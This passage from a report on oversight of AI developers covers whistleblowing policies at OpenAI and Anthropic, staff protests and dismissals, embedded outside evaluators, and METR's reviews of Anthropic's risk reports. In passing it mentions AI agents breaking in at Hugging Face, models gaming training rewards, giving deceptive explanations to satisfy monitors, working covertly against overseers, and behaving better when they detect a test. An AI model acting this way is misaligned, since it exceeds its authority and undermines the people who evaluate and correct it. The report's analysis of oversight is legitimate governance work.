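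The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and also rule on the risk reports. If a critic showed them that a model had crossed the threshold, they could therefore respond that the threshold had been set in the wrong place. But Anthropic still declared, four months after the July rewording, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, before it had observed the doubling in the pace of progress that the threshold describes.

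## Staff channels and outside evaluators at AI developers

Most employees of AI developers do not sit on a review body, but one who thinks a new model is dangerous can tell her manager or use the company's reporting line. At Anthropic and OpenAI, she may now also be able to talk to an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with staff-like access. She can also go public, though until 2024 doing so could cost a departing OpenAI employee most of her wealth.

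### The price of leaving OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing employees from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*.

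The news site Vox reported the terms that May. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them, and OpenAI promised to drop the clause and release former staff from it. The company also said it had never taken back anyone's shares. If that is right, the clause could have kept people quiet without ever being enforced.

In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and let employees report safety concerns anonymously. Several signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI says it had opened an anonymous hotline that April (OpenAI, 2026). But the signatories objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Anthropic, which had put non-disparagement terms in some of its own agreements, said in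 July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

### Two reporting policies

OpenAI published three pages of reporting rules in October 2024 and replaced them with thirteen pages in January 2026. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI safety concerns". Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other complaints went through unpublished policies, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies who want to raise concerns.

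| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else working for the company | Employees and board members, and apparently partner research groups |
| What counts | Misconduct, or a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | A manager or the compliance team, among others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
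| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside service |
| What follows | An investigation of misconduct, or a review of a safety concern | Depends on the suspected breach |
| Route to the board | The compliance team may pass a case to a board committee | The president, who sits on the board |

OpenAI accepts almost any concern about its models but reviews it narrowly. The compliance team, with help from specialists, checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. It does not have to judge whether they were right, and OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation.

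Suppose Tarrant, the lift engineer, worked there and objected to a model instead of a brake lining. If her director had never seen the full test record, the compliance team could take her objection to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. If he had seen it and gone ahead anyway, the team could close the case. This limit makes some sense, because compliance officers can find out who saw which evidence but can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

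OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy sets no deadline for safety concerns and promises only to tell the employee when the review has finished. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer's, but found no right of appeal in it and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go straight to the board's safety committee.

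Under Anthropic's policy, the test is whether the company has broken its own rules, so the answer doesn't depend on who liked the decision. But the policy covers only existing rules, and nobody can now report Anthropic for breaking the pledge to stop training that it dropped in February 2026. An employee who thinks a decision is unwise but within the rules can use a general forum for safety suggestions, which Anthropic lists alongside the anonymous channel and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services.

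At Anthropic, reports of a breach go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, now Sam McCandlish, who also interprets the rules and, with the chief executive, approves risk reports. He will often receive complaints about his own decisions. An employee who wants to avoid him can go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Both could fix a problem quickly, but they are not independent of the people a serious complaint would probably concern.

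### What the law adds

A company's promise not to punish people may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI warns that American technology companies usually hire people "at will", so managers are free to dismiss them, and that a policy creates no enforceable right unless it does so explicitly. Employees who report only inside the company can also lose legal protection. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, does not cover an employee who told her company but not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

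AIWI also cites SEC figures showing that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95 per cent of people in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so the real difference in retaliation rates could be quite different from the one they imply. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = 6.3). Part of the gap arises because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained, but that doesn't make internal reporting any safer for the employee.

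California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, either within the company or to the authorities. Large developers must run an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. AIWI found neither the monthly nor the quarterly duty in OpenAI's policy, although the company may be meeting both in practice. OpenAI seems to go further than the law by opening its anonymous channel to all staff.

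European Union rules protect more people, including former employees, job applicants and suppliers. They also protect some people who go to the press. According to OpenAI's summary of the rules, an employee may be covered if she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or if telling the authorities would expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy evidence. California's law has no provision for going to the press. In both places, OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects.

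The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies in 2025, one company, which AIWI did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### Going public in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher, later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Among the figures for the State Department's Dissent Channel, only the roughly 1,000 signatures against the 2017 travel ban come near that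 share.

The letter was mild dissent, however. It asked governments to act and did not demand that any employer stop anything immediately, so a chief executive could agree with it without immediate harm to the company. The federal staff who signed declarations in 2025, by contrast, were attacking their own agencies' policies.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, made a sharper protest on 7 September, when he announced his resignation on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were caught in a race to get there first.

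Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with part of this, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who started the company's stress-testing team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

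Few organisations in any industry would let managers say such things about their product. But in the remarks quoted, neither man endorsed Coxon's charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, and their views were not far from the leadership's. Five days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. The posts are good evidence that Anthropic staff can describe the danger in public, but weaker evidence that they can attack the company's strategy while still working there.

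Coxon's resignation, the letter and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may each have hastened Amodei's call. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted that their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The report, summarised by Daily Sabah, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some of them thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use. They worried about models that learn to game training rewards or give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

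Anonymous sources like these can establish that an argument is going on. Two dozen people are too many for the argument to be one disgruntled team's invention, and neither company denied it in its quoted reply. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow or hold back releases. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The two dozen sources cannot show how common the doubts are. If Wang's guess is roughly right, they are about one in 600 or 700 of the industry's staff, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. The sources may have stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, or only because they were describing confidential models.

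### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

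OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

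The public evidence doesn't settle which account is true. When Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron's work, his emails and sworn testimony showed why, but here there are only the two sides' statements. All three researchers had voiced alarm in public before they lost their jobs, and Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so. This is equally consistent with a company that tolerated open criticism and dismissed them over confidential data, and with one that lost patience with their criticism.

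The effect of the three dismissals on colleagues may not depend on the answer. OpenAI's policy protects staff who report to "outside authorities", and its examples are government agencies and Congress. METR is neither, and the same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee whose job includes talking to METR therefore has to judge for herself which details she may share, and the dismissals showed her that she could lose her job over a misjudgement, or an accusation of one. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of this in a letter to the company's safety leadership. They also urged OpenAI to keep working with outsiders, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

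### Evaluators inside the building

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, from another non-profit, for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report still revealed the scale of the incident, which gave OpenAI some reason to find outsiders uncomfortable.

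In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman also promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. These terms were a concession, because Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication.

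Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In effect, an engineer who does not trust the reporting line can raise a concern with someone Anthropic does not pay.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator works on a narrow subject and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at that level.

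OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The terms below come mostly from Mowshowitz's (thezvi) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
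| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

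Each of these is useful, but together they fall well short of employee-like access, as many researchers immediately complained. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own.

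The rules on Apollo's contact with staff matter most for dissent. OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can ask for others. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

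Confirmation protects readers from office gossip, and the right to report a refusal has some value. But a worried employee would have to let OpenAI know that she was talking, which removes much of the reason to go to an outsider. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can also request publication delays under the terms it announced, but it may not demand that Apollo cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

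The companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, in which supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's staff similarly have desks and laptops at Anthropic, but they are there by agreement and would have to leave if it ended, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to independent assessments, though a company could presumably meet that commitment with a less demanding assessor.

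METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, which helps keep it independent. But it uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Evaluators need access to do their work, and a harsh report may put future access at risk.

### What METR managed to publish

Besides the 2025 pilot review, METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which give some idea of how far a hosted critic can go. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought several steps in Anthropic's argument were weak. It said the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident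 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, evidence that is unavailable to a reviewer judging a model before release.

METR's May review of the February report's section on automated AI research examined a judgement that rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A sample that small can miss a minority view. If one colleague in six disagreed with the rest, a random sample of 16 would include none of the dissenters about 5 per cent of the time ((5/6)¹⁶).

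The October review had tighter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. After comments from Anthropic, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

On 5 November, METR published two documents on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after spending about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also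 thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, 1.97, which was about 1.5 per cent below the threshold of two set in its rules. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Given that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered only because of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning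 threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote under her own name that the threshold looked already crossed.

A hosted critic could tell the public that its host's published wording was more reassuring than the host's private assessment. Only someone who had seen both could have noticed this, and an employee who revealed it without permission would have been breaching confidentiality.

Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made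 METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, and acknowledged that the causes were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are probably sincere, but outsiders cannot weigh them without the redacted evidence.

McCandlish pointed out that the November work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The work shows what METR could publish under the older, high-access terms. The new terms limit redactions to narrow categories, and it is unclear whether "information that could help competitors" would still qualify for redaction.

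Outside evaluations can come out late, and better terms for evaluators won't necessarily fix that. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date it assessed. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

METR has also not yet had to publish a finding that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to run. In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and of the July models, it disputed the reasoning or the wording but agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat such a finding, or whether METR would still have desks at the company a year later.

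Anthropic partly conceded the narrower dispute. Five days after METR's review, it declared in its securities filing that the threshold had been met, based on future models. It did not accept that the July models had already crossed it.
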